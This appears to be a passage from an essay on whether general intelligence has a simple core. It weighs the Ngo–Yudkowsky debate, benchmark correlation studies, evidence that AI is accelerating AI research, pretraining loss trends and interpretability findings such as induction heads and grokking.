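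Christiano's argument implies steady progress, because developers select for useful abilities throughout development. Pope likewise wrote in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* that he expected no sudden jump from being better at some tasks to being better at all of them.

Those who explain the human gap by brain size can point to GPT-3. It had nearly the same design as GPT-2 but over a hundred times as many *parameters*, the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns. It could pick up many tasks from a few examples in its instructions, which GPT-2 did poorly. Greater size can therefore produce new abilities, at least in artificial networks. But a larger network may also learn algorithms that don't fit in a smaller one, so we can't tell from the design alone whether it reasons differently.

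Language models also complicate the view that people can absorb a culture because of their social motives. The bonobo Kanzi fits that view, since he grew up among people but learned only a little of what they know. But a language model learns algebra from text with no childhood, no teachers it cares about and no wish to share a goal. Social motives may be how human children get the information, rather than something every learner needs.

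### The 2021 predictions

Ngo began by saying that AI systems had repeatedly solved problems that people expected to require general intelligence, but could do almost nothing else. The best chess program was essentially useless for real-world tasks, and the systems that mastered Go and protein folding were far from generalising to other problems. Ngo expected this pattern to continue until after AI was superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many kinds of science. He thought Yudkowsky disagreed.

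Yudkowsky answered that he could accept an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, before any catastrophe. He found it harder to accept one designing molecular machines that proteins could be made to build, which he considered a different order of problem.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI described in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. This fits Ngo's forecast about theorems, but Yudkowsky had explicitly allowed for it too, so it can't do much to decide between their views.

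How Claude produced the proof is a problem for both Ngo and Yudkowsky. Ngo's examples were narrow systems, while Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes software and answers medical questions. Someone who believes in a core can therefore say that Claude already has some of it. But Yudkowsky had never said how much of the core such a proof requires. If Claude could have produced it with or without the core, the proof is not evidence that Claude has the core.

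Mathematics is also unusual because a computer can check the work. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which software verifies every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A reasoner who made one unnoticed error per million lines would have left about 17 in the proof. The checker catches such errors, which removes the difficulty that Shulman described. No such checker exists for a business plan or a theory of ageing, so skill at proofs may not carry over to them.

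There would be better evidence if an AI became superhuman at open-ended science but remained helpless at everything else, which would support Ngo's view, or if it made large gains at the same time in subjects with little in common, without new training in each, which would support Yudkowsky's.

### How smooth progress has been

To look for such leaps, researchers combine results from many *benchmarks*, or standard tests, into one index. The units of these indices depend on statistical assumptions, as IQ points do, so progress that looks like a straight line on one index could look like a steep curve on another. A sudden change in slope is more informative than the curve's overall shape.

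The research group Epoch AI compared four measures of AI ability and found that three began to rise faster around the time that developers introduced *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers had also started to rely more on *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. The fourth measure, based on an unusual programming test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. The test gives models five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI suggests recent training had not focused on. A newly acquired core of general intelligence should have improved results on this test too, so this is modest evidence that the gains were more specific.

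In the best-known recent finding, an 11-week investigation by METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (summarised in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models reduced the figure to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to help from AI. Outsiders can't fully check this, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence METR considered most informative, which Anthropic removed.

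Whether Mythos was a jump depends partly on which models one counts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models are consistent with a single step up when Anthropic introduced Mythos, with the same pace of progress before and after. If the company's unreleased models are included, the pattern is a broader acceleration instead. Gaps in the fossil record can similarly make a more gradual change look like a single step.

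The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist explains the figures differently in the comment page *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, with each company speeding up once. Perhaps both benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later. If so, the acceleration came more from the spread of a technique than from AI doing research.

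If METR is right about the cause, AI systems have begun to improve AI in a way our ancestors couldn't improve their own brains. As Yudkowsky noted in 2013, people never managed to use the gains from farming or science to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more research work is needed to double the pace of AI progress. Some progress comes from extra computing power, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where experiments and labour matter equally, the work done by researchers would therefore have to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra guesses about ten times, because the easiest discoveries are made first.

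A loop like this could make progress very fast even if general intelligence has no small core. It needs only AI systems that are good at AI research, and that ability could come from many separate skills. Faster progress is therefore much better evidence about the pace of AI than about what makes a mind general.

### A sudden drop in prediction error

A sharper break appears in *pretraining*, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Researchers measure how well the model predicts by its *perplexity*. A perplexity of four means that the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is equivalent to a choice among four equally likely options. The logarithm of perplexity is the model's *loss*.

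In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed figures for 13 OpenAI models, all tested on the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

This looks like the sharp change that the core view expects, but there are ordinary explanations. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement error. OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on a small amount of text.

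Loss is also an incomplete guide to ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers have also noticed the opposite mismatch, in which the break in OpenAI's loss does not appear in two indices of ability. They suggest that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

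When OpenAI published its figures, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. This is a fair criticism of forecasters, but it also applies to his own theory. A worked-out theory of the core should include a rough estimate of how well a system must predict the world before the core appears.

### One ability or many

If something like a core drives AI progress, models that are good at one thing should be good at most others, and they usually are. Epoch AI compared model rankings on pairs of benchmarks, drawn from a set of 17, and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

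Statisticians can also look for the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, this combination accounts for about half of the variation. Three 2026 analyses report larger shares: *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, *One Capability or Many* and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

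| Analysis | Data | Variation that one factor explains |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | benchmarks created since 2023 | about 50% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| *One Capability or Many* | recent leading models | 79% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |

In people, the equivalent general factor usually explains 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in test scores. This comparison doesn't show that AI systems have more of a core than humans do. The benchmarks may overlap, as *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* warns, and models differ far more than people in size and training, which affects every score.

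Shared progress can produce a strong general factor even when the abilities are unrelated. Suppose separate teams improve a company's models at chess and at poetry, and both scores rise by one point a year for five years, with independent random variation in each (a variance of 0.5). The two scores will correlate at about 0.8 across all the models, but not at all among models from the same year.

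Epoch AI makes the same distinction by describing two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, developers work on each ability separately, and all the scores rise because customers want all the abilities. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

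The exceptions therefore matter more than the general factor. Epoch AI found a weaker second pattern, which it named "Claudiness" because versions of Claude showed it most. These models did well at tasks that involve using a computer, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding, and the benefit apparently didn't spread to everything. Epoch AI counts this as slight evidence for the contingent world. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between scores on a coding test and scores on a test of difficult general knowledge, though it is based on few models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each model a single score, but also says that one number can't fully describe what a model can do.

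Human abilities are uneven too, and people with good general reasoning still need years to learn surgery, so unevenness alone doesn't rule out a core. AI developers' spending is harder to reconcile with a strong core. Epoch AI notes that developers invest heavily in practice tasks for particular industries, which would be a strange use of money if improving one general ability were enough. But practice in one industry might also help in others, and outsiders have little data on how much it does.

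### Looking for a core inside a model

Even perfect correlations between scores wouldn't show what causes them. To find a core, researchers would have to identify a mechanism inside a trained network that operates when the model proves a theorem, plans a journey and corrects a program. Disabling it should ruin all three abilities while leaving the model's knowledge of primes, trains and code intact. The knowledge has to remain intact because disabling the parts that read English would also ruin all three. The mechanism should also have a short description. The most convincing test would be to add the mechanism to a model that lacked it and see whether that model improved at all three tasks without practising any of them.

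Nobody has publicly reported finding a mechanism that passes these tests. Researchers have found smaller mechanisms inside neural networks, and two of these resemble parts of what Yudkowsky describes.

In 2022 Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described *induction heads*, components of language models that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it then will follow it again. They work on text about any subject, and even on random sequences. In the small models the team could study most closely, induction heads formed during a short period of training, just as the models abruptly got better at using earlier text to predict later text. So a compact and widely useful mechanism can appear suddenly in a network. However, this mechanism is only a sophisticated form of copying and doesn't choose between plans.

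In 2023 Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. At first it memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. Much later, its score on new examples rose suddenly to nearly 100 per cent. It had learned to treat numbers as rotations around a circle, a method that works for every pair. This resembles the core view, in that a short general method replaced a long list of answers. But the method had been forming gradually since well before the score jumped, so a sudden improvement on a test can come from a mechanism that developed gradually.

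The training procedure in AI is general and clearly compact. A few hundred lines of code can define and train a small language model. Pope notes that the same basic network design, the transformer, can learn to handle text, images, sound and games. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one much simpler process, training a system to compress data. (Predicting text and compressing it are equivalent, because a good predictor needs to store only what it failed to predict.) The compactness of the training procedure is probably the best support from AI for the idea that something simple lies behind general intelligence.

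The learning procedure is still not quite the core that Yudkowsky describes, which searches for actions that lead to a goal. A system that only predicts text doesn't have to do that, and developers use further training to make it pursue tasks. The procedure can learn algebra from human writing but would learn almost nothing from random letters, so its few hundred lines of code produce general ability only when combined with the vast amount of knowledge that human culture has accumulated. If brains use a similarly short learning procedure, chimpanzees probably have most of it too, since their cortex has the same basic layout as ours.
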